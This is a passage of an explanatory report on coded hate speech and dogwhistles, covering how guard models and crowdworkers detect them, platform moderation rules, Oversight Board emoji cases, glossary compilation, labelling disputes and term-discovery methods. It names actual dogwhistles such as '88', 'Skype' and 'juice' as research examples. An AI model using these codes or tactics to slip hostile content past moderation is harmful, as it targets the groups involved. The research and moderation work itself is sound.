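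| Model | Original post | Calm argument | Group named in code | Disclaimers and hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (OpenAI) | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| ShieldGemma-2B (Google) | 82.2 | 61.1 | 37.0 | 10.7 |
| LlamaGuard3-1B (Meta) | 71.2 | 16.5 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B (Alibaba) | 57.9 | 27.7 | 70.8 | 42.1 |
| Average of all twelve | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |

The average falls from 76.8% for the original posts to 32.9% for the coded versions, but the code accounts for only about 11 points of that drop. The other 33 points come from rewriting the abuse as an argument. Qwen3Guard did far better once the group's name was in code, which Su and colleagues take as greater sensitivity to coded references. It is hard to be sure, because the main test included no harmless texts, and a model that called everything hateful would have scored 100%. Qwen3Guard may have just flagged the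 odd phrasing.

100% is not a fair target either. Three human annotators checked 500 examples of each kind and could identify the targeted group in 99.8% of the plain arguments but only 75.6% of the coded ones, so some of the coded texts were probably too obscure for anybody. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier and several are very small, so the strongest language models of late 2026 would probably do better.

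In a further test, Su and colleagues added the argument's unstated premise, such as that the group harms the community, to the prompt. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, then recognised 92.4% of the texts with disclaimers and hints, up from 23.0%. They conclude that the models can recognise hostility but fail to infer the missing premise. That is plausible, although a prompt that states the hostile premise already supplies most of the inference.

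The codes in this test also differ from many real ones. A language model generated them, and a program chose the versions that best preserved the original meaning, so a reader had some chance of working out the group from the sentence. By contrast, nobody can tell from the word "Skype" alone that it means Jews, and a model that hasn't been trained on that use can only infer it from the rest of the post.

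## Why human moderators miss it or cannot act on it

A coded post that gets past the software can still reach a human moderator, often because another user reports it. A moderator who does not know the code will see a harmless post. Training can teach moderators the code, but they may still have to leave the post up, because its words attack nobody openly and the writer can deny the coded meaning.

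### How often untrained readers recognise a dogwhistle

In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) tested how well ordinary people recognise dogwhistles. They compiled 100 sentences: 50 contained a one-word dogwhistle from Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary, 25 used a word from the glossary innocently, and 25 contained no listed word. Two team members labelled the sentences separately and kept only those they agreed on.

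The team then recruited 62 crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and collected 720 sets of answers. Workers decided whether each sentence contained a dogwhistle. If they thought one did, they picked the word and its meaning from seven options, one of which was "not sure" or "not listed". The team also gave the test to four language models, once without examples and once with a few solved ones, but the models had to supply the word and its meaning themselves. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The models' scores with examples are in brackets.

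| | Is there a dogwhistle? | Which word is it? | What does it mean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 66.8 | 49.0 | 47.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.0 (76.0) | 58.0 (65.7) | 52.0 (60.6) |
| GPT-4 | 85.0 (86.6) | 59.8 (71.1) | 54.6 (67.0) |
| Mixtral | 68.0 (81.0) | 59.0 (69.0) | 58.0 (67.0) |
| Gemini | 81.0 (86.7) | 69.7 (75.5) | 66.7 (73.5) |

Every model was more accurate than the workers at every step. The workers had a higher F-score in only one comparison, noticing a dogwhistle, where they scored 0.65, compared with 0.62 for Mixtral without examples.

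The workers' accuracy scores overstate how well they did, because half of the sentences contained no dogwhistle and someone who answered "no dogwhistle" every time would be 50% accurate at all three steps. If half of the 720 answers concerned coded sentences, the published accuracy and F-scores imply that the workers noticed a dogwhistle in about 61% of the coded sentences and wrongly saw one in about 28% of the others. They identified the right word in about 26% of the coded sentences and the right meaning in about 22%. So even when they correctly sensed a code, they usually pointed to the wrong word or to none, and a moderator who did the same would have trouble explaining a removal.

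By the same calculation, Gemini, when given examples, produced the right word for about 78% of coded sentences but wrongly flagged about 27% of innocent ones. It identified far more codes than the workers did, but wrongly flagged innocent sentences no less often.

None of this measures how well professional moderators do. The workers had no training in the codes, no company guidelines and no colleagues to ask. Someone who reviews hate speech every day would probably recognise more of the terms from having seen them before. But the workers knew they were looking for dogwhistles, and moderators get no such warning. Kruk and colleagues also used plainly innocent sentences to screen out careless workers, which should have raised the average. They left a comparison with experts to later work.

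### When reasoning does not help

GPT-4o-mini failed to detect that "Suédois" ("Swedes") was code for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent in a French comment that translates as "No more expensive than teachers and Swedes." Its output suggested that the writer might be referring to the cost of living in Sweden or to a service there. This reading is wrong but reasonable, since nothing in the sentence points to the coded meaning.

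*ToxiFrench* argues that moderators don't need universal knowledge because they can work out hostility from context, and that a detector should do the same. That is true of some disguises, such as "Aldophite Laire" in its dataset, which a French speaker can say aloud and recognise as Adolf Hitler. But a reader has to know the code already to understand "Suédois". A human unfamiliar with it would plausibly make the model's mistake, given the crowdworkers' results, but this hasn't been tested.

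Even fluent readers are often unsure. The dataset's main annotator, a native French speaker, relabelled 500 comments and marked nearly 10% of them "maybe".

### What the rules let a moderator remove

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, bans "direct attacks" on people based on characteristics such as race, religion or disability. As of October 2026, Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy also treats some words as "frequently used proxies" for these characteristics, depending on local usage, but it does not list the words. Under its *Community Standards*, Meta may also remove "ambiguous or implicit language" when context makes the violation reasonably clear.

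So Meta does not exempt coded posts, but a moderator has to establish both whom the word stands for and what the post does to them. The policy's list of attacks includes comparing people to animals, calling for their exclusion, and claiming that Jews control the media or the banks. A Type I dogwhistle, which only signals what kind of person the speaker is, may do none of these things. Someone who writes "88" reveals a good deal about himself without attacking any group in that post. (Meta has separate rules about dangerous organisations.)

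"Zionist" is the best-documented example of a proxy. It normally refers to supporters of a political movement, whom Meta allows people to insult, but some writers use it to mean Jews or Israelis. According to Meta's *Update from the Policy Forum on our approach to ‘Zionist’* (2024), the company used to treat the word as a proxy only when a post compared Zionists to rats or when the context made the meaning clear, as in a post that mentioned Jews celebrating Passover and then added, "I hate those Zionists."

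In July 2024, after consulting 145 experts and organisations, Meta extended the rule to several other attacks:

- claims that Zionists run the world or control the media;
- comparisons to pigs, filth or vermin;
- calls for physical harm;
- denials of existence;
- mockery for having a disease.

If a post combines "Zionist" with one of these attacks and isn't explicitly about the political movement, a moderator can remove it without proving what the writer meant.

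Suppose, as in the earlier keyword example, that a word appears in 10,000 posts, of which 300 are coded, and that 150 of the coded posts and 20 of the innocent ones also contain a listed attack. The rule would remove those 170 posts with a precision of 88%, compared with 3% for blocking the word. Its recall would be only 50%, because it would leave up the 150 coded posts that contain no listed attack.

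Opponents of the change were more worried about innocent posts. 7amleh (2024), a Palestinian digital rights group, objected in a joint statement with Jewish Voice for Peace and other organisations that it would further confuse a political ideology with Jewish or Israeli identity. Meta acknowledged that people worldwide were nowhere near agreeing on what "Zionist" means. It has since rewritten its general policy on hate. The current version does not mention "Zionist" and no longer lists denials of existence among the banned attacks, so it is unclear how much of the 2024 rule still applies.

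TikTok restricts some indirectly hostile posts to adults and keeps them out of the For You feed, its main stream of recommended videos, but does not remove them. Its August 2025 guidelines, which the company attached to TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), apply these limits to "insinuations" that may demean a protected group. TikTok may also block a hashtag that has become "overwhelmingly associated" with content that breaks its rules, which lets it act on a coded term without judging each use.

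The previous version (TikTok, 2024) banned "explicit or implicit content" that attacks a protected group, and let the company keep indirectly demeaning posts out of the feed. The rules may have changed again, since TikTok planned to replace the 2025 text on 24 September 2026, according to Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026), a record of changes to the document.

YouTube's *Hate speech policy* has no rule about coded terms. It treats implied calls for violence as real threats, and it bans conspiracy theories about protected groups and stereotypes that incite hatred. One example it gives of a banned statement is the claim that a group has "an agenda to run the world". If the writer replaces the group's name with a code, the moderator has to work out the target before applying the rule. In a separate document, YouTube promises that its policies will keep up with "coded language"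 and describes an internal team, the Intelligence Desk, that monitors news, social media and user reports.

### Two posts with monkey emojis

The Oversight Board is an independent panel that rules on disputed moderation decisions at Meta. Its *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) concerns two coded posts from May 2025 that reviewers left up.

One was a Facebook video from Brazil. It showed a scene from the film *The Hangover*, dubbed into Portuguese, in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. The user labelled the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid" and added text about boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football. The caption was a single monkey emoji. The video had more than 22,000 views, and 12 people reported it.

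The other was a comment on an Instagram video from Ireland. The person who made the video had seen teenagers shout a racist slur at a Black woman. The commenter did not support the video's message, hoped the situation would "blow up", and looked forward to "glorious fun" with "all the" people, whom the comment represented with monkey emojis. Sixty-two people reported the comment.

Meta's software flagged both posts as possible violations. It then classified the Brazilian one as acceptable and took no action on the Irish one because it could not confidently identify the comment as English. Meta did not prioritize the users' reports for human review. When the users appealed, human reviewers left both posts up.

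Meta gave the Board several reasons: ambiguous context, incomplete review, misapplied guidance on emojis, and problems with language and tools. In the Brazilian case, a fault prevented proper translation and sent the post to a first reviewer who did not know Portuguese. That reviewer could see a clip about a monkey with a monkey emoji underneath, which is how most people use the emoji. To see the insult, a reader had to understand the added text and know that rival fans taunt Black players with monkey noises.

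Missing the Irish comment is harder to excuse. It was in English under a video about racism, and the emojis had no obvious innocent meaning. Meta's internal guidance already listed the monkey and the banana among the emojis that people may use to compare a protected group with animals.

After the Board selected the cases, Meta's specialists reviewed the posts and decided that both broke the rules, and the company removed them in July 2025. In February 2026 the Board confirmed that both posts violated the ban on dehumanising comparisons, which lists comparing Black people to apes as an example. It found that a milder measure, such as a warning screen, would not have been enough. It told Meta to check its software's training data for examples of hateful emojis in all languages, and to make sure that posts reach reviewers who know the language and the region.

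The Board chose these cases to explore this problem, so they do not show how often reviewers make such mistakes. But comparing Black people to monkeys is among the best-known racist insults, and Meta had told its reviewers about the emoji. Reviewers are likely to do worse with a code that is not in their guidance.

### The context and time a reviewer gets

Meta tells its reviewers to consider images, captions, text on the video, the main post and related comments, but in practice they may see less. When it changed the "Zionist" rule in July 2024, Meta acknowledged that its tools and reviewers "often have limited context" and that extra nuances make rules harder to apply quickly. In the Brazilian case, the first reviewer could not even read the post.

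The Oversight Board reports that Meta audits its review teams weekly and holds sessions every two weeks where reviewers can ask about the rules. The decision does not include how long any reviewer spent on either post. At one minute per post, reviewers would need about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts, to read each day's 10,000 posts in the keyword example. They would need more time to check the surrounding comments.

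Until 7 January 2025, Meta used software to find and remove hateful posts without waiting for a complaint. It now generally relies on reports from users and selected outside organisations, except in some crises and for certain high-risk trends. This makes dogwhistles harder to catch, because people who don't know a code have no reason to report it, and the in-group may enjoy the post.

Meta now uses large language models as a second check on some of its moderation decisions, but mainly for posts that its systems have flagged for removal. This can prevent harmless posts from being removed by mistake, but it can't find hostile posts that nobody flagged. Meta did not use the models in the emoji cases.

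### Whom strict evidence protects

Meta told the Oversight Board that its classifiers prioritize removing explicit violations to avoid wrongful removals. The risk of wrongful removals is a serious argument for requiring strong evidence, and the Board found some support for it. The Board looked at the 150 public posts with monkey emojis that drew the most engagement on Facebook and Instagram over a year. Most accompanied videos of monkeys, memes or harmless pranks. In discussions about Black people, some users were racist, while others were condemning racism or seemed to be Black people joking about themselves. Banning the emoji would remove the harmless and anti-racist posts along with the racist ones.

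A strict standard of evidence also protected the writers of three posts that contained "from the river to the sea", a phrase that some people hear as a call to destroy Israel and others as support for Palestinians. Axios' *Meta oversight board rules pro-Palestinian phrase not hate speech violation* (2024) reports that the Board found signs of solidarity with Palestinians in the posts and no call for violence or exclusion, and let them stand. A moderator who treated the phrase as proof of hatred would have removed all three.

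But the argument does not justify leaving up the two emoji posts. The rule already covered them, and their text and setting gave Meta's specialists enough evidence to change the decision. The Oversight Board's *Media conspiracy cartoon* (2024) describes a similar failure. The cartoon hinted that Jews control the media and depicted "BLM", for Black Lives Matter, as a monkey. Meta's public rules banned both, yet the company left the cartoon up until the Board pointed it out. Better reviewing would have caught these posts without lowering the standard of evidence.

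A third group of posts does test the standard. Meta's *Posts displaying South Africa apartheid era flag* (2025) describes a set of nostalgic photographs, including one of a Black ice cream vendor selling to white children. The caption expressed fondness for the period and asked people to "read between the lines", with a winking face and an "OK" hand after the phrase. The writer came close to saying outright that the post had a hidden meaning. Meta nevertheless found that the post did not break its rules on hate speech or dangerous organisations, and in April 2025 the Board upheld the decision to leave it up. A rule that requires an identifiable attack will protect some people who intend the coded meaning as well as those who don't.

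In 2022, in a case about a cartoon that depicted Serbs as rats, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta make clear to reviewers that its ban covers implicit references to a group when people would "reasonably" understand them. This standard works for the monkey emoji, which most people understand, but it helps less with "Suédois", because a reasonable French speaker who doesn't visit those forums would think of Sweden.

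Moderators need someone who knows codes like that to explain them. TikTok takes reports from hundreds of outside organisations, partly for this reason. During the emoji cases, CyberWell's *Policy recommendations regarding Meta Oversight Board cases involving coded language* explained that antisemites use "juice" and "tiny hat" as codes for Jews. A moderator who has read this can recognise the code and cite a source for it, but still has to decide whether "juice" in a particular post is the code or just means the drink.

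## Compiling a glossary and labelling examples

A glossary collects explanations of codes like "juice". Software can then search text for the listed terms, and people can label some of the matches as coded or innocent. These labels can be used to train and test a detector, which will repeat any mistakes in the labels it was trained on.

### What the glossary contains

Mendelsohn and colleagues began compiling their glossary from academic literature, which tends to discuss the same few examples. They added blogs, wikis written by volunteers, news coverage of recent campaigns, and articles that expose the vocabulary of hateful forums. Three pages on one of the wikis, RationalWiki, supplied many of the terms.

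The 340 entries have more than 1,000 surface forms, which are variants of the listed terms, such as plurals or closely related phrases. Each extra form can catch more coded posts, but it also brings in more innocent ones. Kruk and colleagues searched 45 Reddit forums and more than a century of speeches in the US Congress for these forms and found about 7.1 million matches. They then dropped "XX", "federal reserve", "based" and "single" from the congressional search because these terms were so common there and an initial check had found no coded uses.

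Mendelsohn's team classified every entry in three ways.

| Classified by | Number of entries |
|---|---|
| Register (where people use the term) | Formal or offline 193; informal or online 147 |
| Type (what the term does) | Signals only the speaker's persona 87; names a concept 118; stands for a group of people 135 |
| Persona (whom the term reveals) | Racist 76; antisemitic 73; transphobic 73; white supremacist 48; Islamophobic 16; thirteen others 54 |

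Each entry has a single persona, although white supremacists are often antisemitic too. The compilers took the persona from the source that explained the term, so the counts partly reflect what journalists and wiki editors chose to write about. Only one entry is classed as misogynistic. For *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025), an expert confirmed 1,401 in-group words from a single forum of incels, a misogynistic online community. Many of those words are invented and have no innocent sense, so they are not dogwhistles, but the gap is still large.

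### One entry

The entry for "sex-based rights" has nine fields. The table paraphrases the explanation and the example.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Dogwhistle | Sex-based rights |
| In-group meaning | Trans people threaten cis (non-trans) women's rights |
| Persona | Transphobic |
| Type | Concept: value |
| Register | Formal |
| Explanation | Many opponents of trans rights claim that those rights are eroding women's "sex-based rights". Taken literally, such rights cannot exist in a country with equality law. The phrase is mostly a slogan like "family values", which sounds wholesome and is easy to deny. |
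| Source | A post on the blogging site Medium by David Allsopp |
| Example | A complaint that supposed leftists who want women to give up these "hard-won" rights are siding with men's rights activists, and that both groups dismiss female trauma |
| Context | A tweet by the novelist J.K. Rowling, 28 June 2020 |

The source and the example let a reader check the compilers' work. In this case, the explanation is based on one blog post by a critic of the phrase.

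The entry dates its example but has no field for when the coded sense arose, which matters for old texts. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that the members of Congress who said "property rights" became steadily more conservative from the 1960s, while the average speaker who said "welfare reform" did not shift until the 1990s. If the coded senses arose with those shifts, a match for "welfare reform" in a speech from 1970 is probably literal. The researchers' own count of racial dogwhistles in Congress, which rises from the civil rights era to the 1990s, includes every match, coded or not. They present it as a check against known history, not as a new finding.

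### Whether a language model can supply entries

Compiling entries by hand is slow, and the compilers cannot look up terms they have never heard of. Language models are trained on far more internet text than any research team has read, so Mendelsohn and colleagues ran two tests on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

In one experiment, researchers asked GPT-3 for examples of dogwhistles using 51 differently worded requests, some general and others about a particular target or in-group. Its answers included 153 of the glossary's 340 terms (45%). It found 69.4% of the formal terms but only 12.9% of the informal online ones. Even among formal terms, its recall ranged from 44.8% for transphobic dogwhistles to 100% for Islamophobic ones. Triple parentheses were the only listed symbol it produced.

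The researchers also checked the terms that GPT-3 offered most often. On average, about two thirds were correct, ranging from 50% for requests for transphobic dogwhistles to 91.3% for general requests. The wrong answers included open conspiracy theories and "I'm not racist but...", which is a figleaf in Saul's sense. Other answers marked wrong may have been dogwhistles that the glossary lacked. For instance, "Second Amendment rights" was marked wrong because it was not listed, though the researchers thought it might have a coded use.

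In the other test, the team supplied the term and asked for its coded sense. They tried 480 terms and variants with 12 prompts each, and the lead author read all 5,760 answers. Some prompts defined a dogwhistle, and some asked what the term "secretly" means. The table shows how often the answer contained the coded sense.

| | Without "secretly" | With "secretly" |
|---|---|---|
| No definition | 8.5% | 29.6% |
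| Definition | 43.7% | 54.3% |

GPT-3 gave at least one correct answer for 80.3% of the dogwhistles, so it had usually learned the coded sense but needed a strong hint to produce it. However, asking for a word's secret meaning implies that it has one, and every term in this test did. The test therefore doesn't measure how often GPT-3 would invent a coded sense for an innocent word, which is the error a compiler checking unfamiliar terms most needs to know about.

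Models can invent explanations. In a trial with five real examples, the same team gave the newer GPT-4 a post containing "Did you see Kyle?", which sounds like the Nazi slogan "Sieg Heil". GPT-4 linked the phrase to white supremacy but wrongly attributed it to a hand sign and a supposed association with the name Kyle. Someone compiling a glossary without checking the explanation might have included it.

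GPT-3's recall was also higher for well-publicised dogwhistles. Mendelsohn's team suspected that the model had partly memorised articles that expose dogwhistles, the same kind of articles from which the glossary was compiled. GPT-3 did worst on obscure online terms, which are the ones a glossary's compiler most needs help finding.

Nobody appears to have repeated either test with a model from 2025 or 2026. In the closest later work, models were asked to define smaller or different sets of words. When Kruk and colleagues asked GPT-4 to define a few dogwhistles, 69.2% of its definitions were fully correct, and adding three to seven coded examples did not change that figure. The percentages fit a set of 13 terms, so GPT-4 defined nine correctly each time.

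Examples helped much more in de Kock and colleagues' study, which used Llama 3.3, a Meta model from 2024. The model correctly defined 44.7% of words from the incel forum when it had only the word and a general description of in-group language. This rose to 90.3% when it also had full instructions and ten posts. With ten posts, it correctly defined 73.5% of words from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum that relies more on acronyms and symbols, which are hard to guess from context. Examples can also mislead. "Apache" refers to a transphobic meme, but all ten posts supplied for it were about real helicopters.

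Today's models would very probably beat GPT-3 on both tests, but it would be hard to say why, because the glossary has been online since 2023 and newer models may have trained on it. A fair repeat would use terms that nobody had documented when the model was trained, with innocent words as a control. For now, it is sensible to have a model draft an entry from real posts and a person check it. Finding unlisted terms automatically is a separate problem, because a system has to find the word before anyone can ask about it.

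### The word, the passage or the whole post

Once a glossary exists, someone has to label examples of its terms in use. A label can apply to a word, a passage or a whole post. A post-level label is enough for a site that only needs to decide whether to remove the post. It is less useful to a moderator who has to explain the decision, or to a researcher studying one term, because a post may contain both coded and innocent words and the label doesn't show which are which.

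Kruk and colleagues kept whole Reddit comments but cut congressional speeches to three sentences around the matched term. They tagged each text with the first listed term they found in it, so a comment that contains two dogwhistles counts as an example of only one.

In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) labelled posts at several levels. They studied indirect language in general, including algospeak, so most of it is not hostile. Two annotators read 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, decided whether each contained a coded expression, and marked the shortest stretch of text that carried it. They then classified how the expression hid its meaning, for example by respelling or by an emoji. Leaving this step until last kept them from finding codes merely because a category existed for them.

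The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance. The annotators scored 0.85 on whether a post was coded, 0.89 on which words carried the code and 0.79 on the method of hiding. About 45% of the posts were coded. If each annotator marked that share as coded, they would agree on about 51% of posts by chance, and a kappa of 0.85 would mean that they agreed on about 93%.

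A detector's score also depends on whether it is tested on whole posts or on the coded expressions within them. With the researchers' classification in its prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had an F-score of 0.84 for deciding whether a post was coded but 0.66 for finding the expression. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.83 and 0.69. Labelling the expressions is worth the extra work because it shows when a model has flagged the right post for the wrong reason.

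### Byrd and McKinney on "terrorist"

Labellers also need to know whether a dogwhistle must be intentional. Saul and the philosopher Anne Quaranto accept unintentional dogwhistles, while the legal scholar Ian Haney-López and the sociologists Rachel Wetts and Robb Willer treat intent as essential.

Kruk and colleagues illustrate the problem with two speeches in Congress. The glossary lists "terrorist" as an Islamophobic dogwhistle that implies Muslims in general are a threat. In 2003 Senator Robert Byrd warned that Americans at home would face a greater threat from terrorists "lying in wait for the chance to cripple our economy". In 2001 Representative Cynthia McKinney spoke of "disquiet in the Muslim world" that the United States would "turn its terrorist campaign into a war against Islam". The researchers label Byrd's sentence an intentional dogwhistle and McKinney's "referential speech",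 meaning that she invokes the coded sense without aiming to discriminate.

The surrounding text supports them on McKinney's purpose. In her speech of 21 September, ten days after the attacks on New York and Washington, she goes on to criticise the Bush administration for calling its military mission a "crusade" and then "Infinite Justice", a name she says is offensive to Muslims (Congressional Record, 2001). It is less clear whether she invokes the coded sense at all. By "terrorist campaign" she evidently means the campaign against terrorism, so she is using the word literally.

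The label on Byrd's sentence is harder to defend. The sentence does not mention Muslims, and terrorists had killed thousands of Americans in 2001. In another speech that year, in the Congressional Record (2003) for 11 February, Byrd opposed the rush to war in Iraq and complained that the Senate was hardly debating it. He warned that sending reservists and the National Guard to the Persian Gulf would leave the country unguarded, and pictured a ship full of soldiers passing another that carried terrorists to America. He did not describe Muslims as a group, or as a threat. The context of the sentence that Kruk's team quotes might support the label, but on its face the sentence makes the same argument as this speech.

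| | Byrd, 2003 | McKinney, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Published label | Intentional dogwhistle | Referential speech |
| Sentence mentions Muslims or Islam | No | Yes |
| Attitude to the coded message | Not stated | Opposed |
| Evidence about intent from a speech | The February speech suggests a literal meaning | The same speech defends Muslims |
| Label that this evidence supports | Literal | Literal, in a passage opposing hostility to Muslims |

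Many Americans in 2003 may well have pictured a Muslim whenever they heard "terrorist", whatever Byrd meant, and that would make the word a covert dogwhistle in Saul's sense. But no labeller can tell how hearers understood the word just by reading the sentence. That requires evidence like the experiments on "inner city".

Deciding whether a dogwhistle must be intentional can affect measured precision more than the quality of the software does. Both sentences come from a collection of 16,550 texts that GPT-4 had judged to be coded. When Kruk's team checked 400 of the texts by hand, 85.3% used the term in the sense given in the glossary, and the figure rose to 89.4% when they accepted other coded senses. For example, one commenter had joked that "the terrorists have truly won" because a film character seemed gay, and the team took "terrorists" to mean liberals, though the line may also be a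 stock joke. The vast majority of the remaining 10.6% were referential or unintentional uses. If those counted as dogwhistles, precision would be close to 100% for the same texts and model.

Annotators can avoid guessing at a writer's intent by judging what a word is evidence of. De Kock and colleagues asked their experts whether seeing a word in a neutral setting would make them more likely to think the writer belonged to the community. This is close to the insider's calculation with Bayes' theorem. The answer applies to the word in general, so someone still has to decide about each use.

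### Counter-speech and mere mention

When Barbara Lee said that "inner city" was a code word, she was doing what philosophers call mentioning the phrase, rather than using it to describe a place. If a labeller can choose only "coded" or "innocent", neither label fits her remark well. Calling it coded would teach a detector to flag critics of racism. Magu and colleagues labelled a similar warning about "googles" and "skypes" innocent, but although that choice is fairer to the writer, it would put Lee's remark in the same class as one about city housing.

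It is better to record both whether the coded sense is present and whether the writer endorses, reports or opposes it. McKinney's case shows why "reports" and "opposes" should be separate from "mentions", since she was defending Muslims without saying anything about the word "terrorist". People who use the labels later can combine the answers to suit their purpose. A moderator would want only the endorsements, while a historian tracing how outsiders learned a code would also want the complaints, which are probably a large part of why "Willie Horton" became a name that liberals used.

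### Who does the labelling

Ordinary crowdworkers are a poor choice for labelling coded sentences, since they identified the right meaning in only about a fifth of them. Kruk and colleagues instead used two experienced team members and discarded any example on which the two disagreed, which removed fewer than five. In a larger collection, the same policy could remove many of the hardest cases and make a detector look better than it is. Firoozfar and colleagues had their annotators discuss each disagreement until they agreed, which keeps the hard cases but leaves no record of the disagreement. Publishing both original labels alongside the agreed one would provide that record.

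High agreement does not prove that the labels are right, because two annotators who learned a code from the same article will make the same mistakes. Members of the in-group could correct these mistakes, but Mendelsohn and colleagues point out that insiders have little reason to help, because explaining a code to outsiders makes it less useful.

### Outsiders and disputed entries

The compilers admit that they are outsiders to nearly all the groups whose language they list. They learn most codes after someone has exposed them, and may mistake a phrase that insiders use innocently for a code. Their terms are all in English and mostly American, so the glossary would not help detect a French code such as "Suédois". It also includes some words that hostile speakers took from the people they target, such as "goy", a Yiddish word for a non-Jew, and "baby mama", which comes from African American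 English. A detector that treated these words as signs of hostility would flag Jewish and Black writers who use them.

A glossary also either includes a term or leaves it out, so "88" and "sex-based rights" have equal status, though very few people write "88" as a political slogan without knowing what it stands for. The linguists Rebecca Lee and Maureen Kosse, whom Mendelsohn's team cites, instead place dogwhistles on two scales, one for the size of the in-group and one for how firmly the coded use is established.

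Many people who say "sex-based rights" would reject the entry. They use the phrase as a plain description of protections that women have, or should have, because of their sex. They would say they have no need for a code because they argue openly about how trans rights affect those protections. This objection is strong for the entry's own example. In the tweet, Rowling states her complaint quite directly, and a reader does not need inside knowledge to see which side she is on. The compilers' best answer is that the phrase may still work as a dogwhistle for readers who don't follow the dispute and hear only a defence of women, but one critic's blog post is not enough evidence to establish this.

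The entry combines three claims: that one side of a dispute favours the phrase, that it has a second meaning some hearers miss, and that this meaning is hostile to trans people. Researchers can test the first by counting who uses the phrase and the second by asking different hearers what they understand. The third depends partly on a moral and political judgement. A glossary would be more useful to people on either side if it gave each claim its own field, with a source and a note of who disputes it.

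Disputes like this can lead a publisher to withdraw a whole glossary. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that fights antisemitism, kept an online glossary of extremism with about 1,000 entries on groups, movements and ideas. According to JTA's *ADL deletes ‘Glossary of Extremism and Hate’ amid flurry of right-wing criticism* (2025), it withdrew all of them on 30 September 2025. Conservatives had objected to the entry on Turning Point USA, the group founded by the murdered activist Charlie Kirk. Elon Musk then posted the entry for "Christian Identity", a small extremist movement, and said that the ADL "hates Christians". The ADL said that more and more entries were outdated and that people had intentionally misrepresented others. The glossary's introduction had warned that a listing reflected the ADL's own judgement of a group's views and did not imply illegal or violent conduct,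 but this evidently did little to prevent the dispute.

A glossary entry shows only that a named source has described a coded use of the term. A label on a passage shows that particular readers, given a certain amount of context, thought the coded sense was present. Neither is enough to call the writer a bigot, and a platform that treats them as proof will punish people for literal speech. In Byrd's case, it would be accurate to record that one research team judged his use of "terrorist" to be an intentional dogwhistle, that the quoted sentence does not mention Muslims, and that the judgement is open to dispute.

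## Finding coded terms that nobody has listed

A glossary contains only terms that somebody has already exposed. Discovery methods start from those terms and look for more. A researcher gives a program a large collection of posts and some known dogwhistles, called seed terms, and the program returns other words and phrases that may be coded. A person then checks them.

*Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) opens with a post from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, promoting a petition to stop "dual citizens" from serving in US governments. The phrase literally means people with two citizenships, but antisemites use it for American Jews, whom they accuse of loyalty to Israel. No word in the post is unusual, so a program needs indirect evidence that "dual citizens" belongs with a known coded term such as "globalist". It can use the words around a term, whole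 posts that resemble known coded ones, who uses the term, or how its meaning has changed.

### Words in similar company

The earliest methods come from euphemism detection, which looks for substitute words such as the jargon of criminal marketplaces. Much of that work used word2vec, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers called a vector. The version that Sasse and colleagues tested works like this:

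1. The program reads the posts and learns which words tend to occur within five words of each other. Words with similar neighbours get similar vectors.
2. It compares the vector of each seed term with those of all other words.
3. It returns the ten most similar words to each seed, then the ten most similar to each of those, and so on for up to ten rounds.

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

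cosine = (sum of the products of matching numbers) ÷ (length of the first vector × length of the second)

Real vectors here have 100 numbers, but this example uses two. If a seed has the vector (3, 4) and another word has (4, 3), their cosine is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, so the words appear in very similar contexts. A word with the vector (4, −3) has a cosine of 0 with the seed and would not be on the list.

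Magu and Luo, who also studied Operation Google, applied this method to hateful code words in 2018. A variant called phrase2vec first joins common pairs or triples of words, so "dual citizens" can have its own vector.

This method is weak at finding dogwhistles because it gives each word only one vector, which blends all the word's uses. If 97% of posts containing "Skype" are about the software, its vector will be close to those of other software names, however hateful the remaining 3% are. A vector close to a slur's also doesn't show that a word is coded, because the plain name of a group and the slurs for it appear among many of the same words.

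### Filling in the blank

A masked language model is trained to predict hidden words. To find new coded terms, researchers sample 2,000 sentences that contain seed terms, hide the seed in each, and collect the words that the model rates most likely to fill the gap. Unlike word2vec, which gives each word a single vector, this method uses the context of each sentence.

But many words fit a gap without being codes. If "dual citizens" were removed from the petition, a model might reasonably fill the gap with "felons", "Muslims" or "immigrants". The model also chooses from a fixed vocabulary of single words and word fragments, so it could never return "dual citizens" or an unfamiliar new spelling.

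The Euphemistic Phrase Detector, which Wanzheng Zhu and Suma Bhat published in 2021, extends the idea to phrases. It extracts phrases that recur in the posts and uses word2vec to keep the 1,000 closest to the seeds, so it cannot return any phrase outside that set. It then replaces the seed with each phrase in the sampled sentences, uses a masked language model to estimate how probable each new sentence is, and returns the phrases from the most probable sentences.

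### EarShot

Sasse and colleagues' own system, EarShot, compares whole posts before it looks for terms:

1. A language model turns every post into a vector that represents its overall meaning.
2. For each post that contains a seed term, EarShot finds the most similar other post. The two need not share any words.
3. It extracts candidate terms from the posts it has found, in one of two ways. In the direct version, a language model reads each post and lists any dogwhistles in it. In the cheaper version, a hate speech classifier or a language model first discards posts that it judges harmless, and a keyword extractor, a program that picks out a text's most important words, then supplies the candidates.

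The direct version can return phrases of any length, but its prompt contains only a definition of dogwhistles and a single post, so the model can't compare several uses of a suspicious word. To identify a term like "dual citizens", it has to rely on what it learned in training or on a guess from one example. The version that filters posts with classifiers may discard the posts that contain dogwhistles, because the classifiers are designed to detect open hostility and dogwhistles tend to receive low toxicity scores.

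### The FETCH! benchmark

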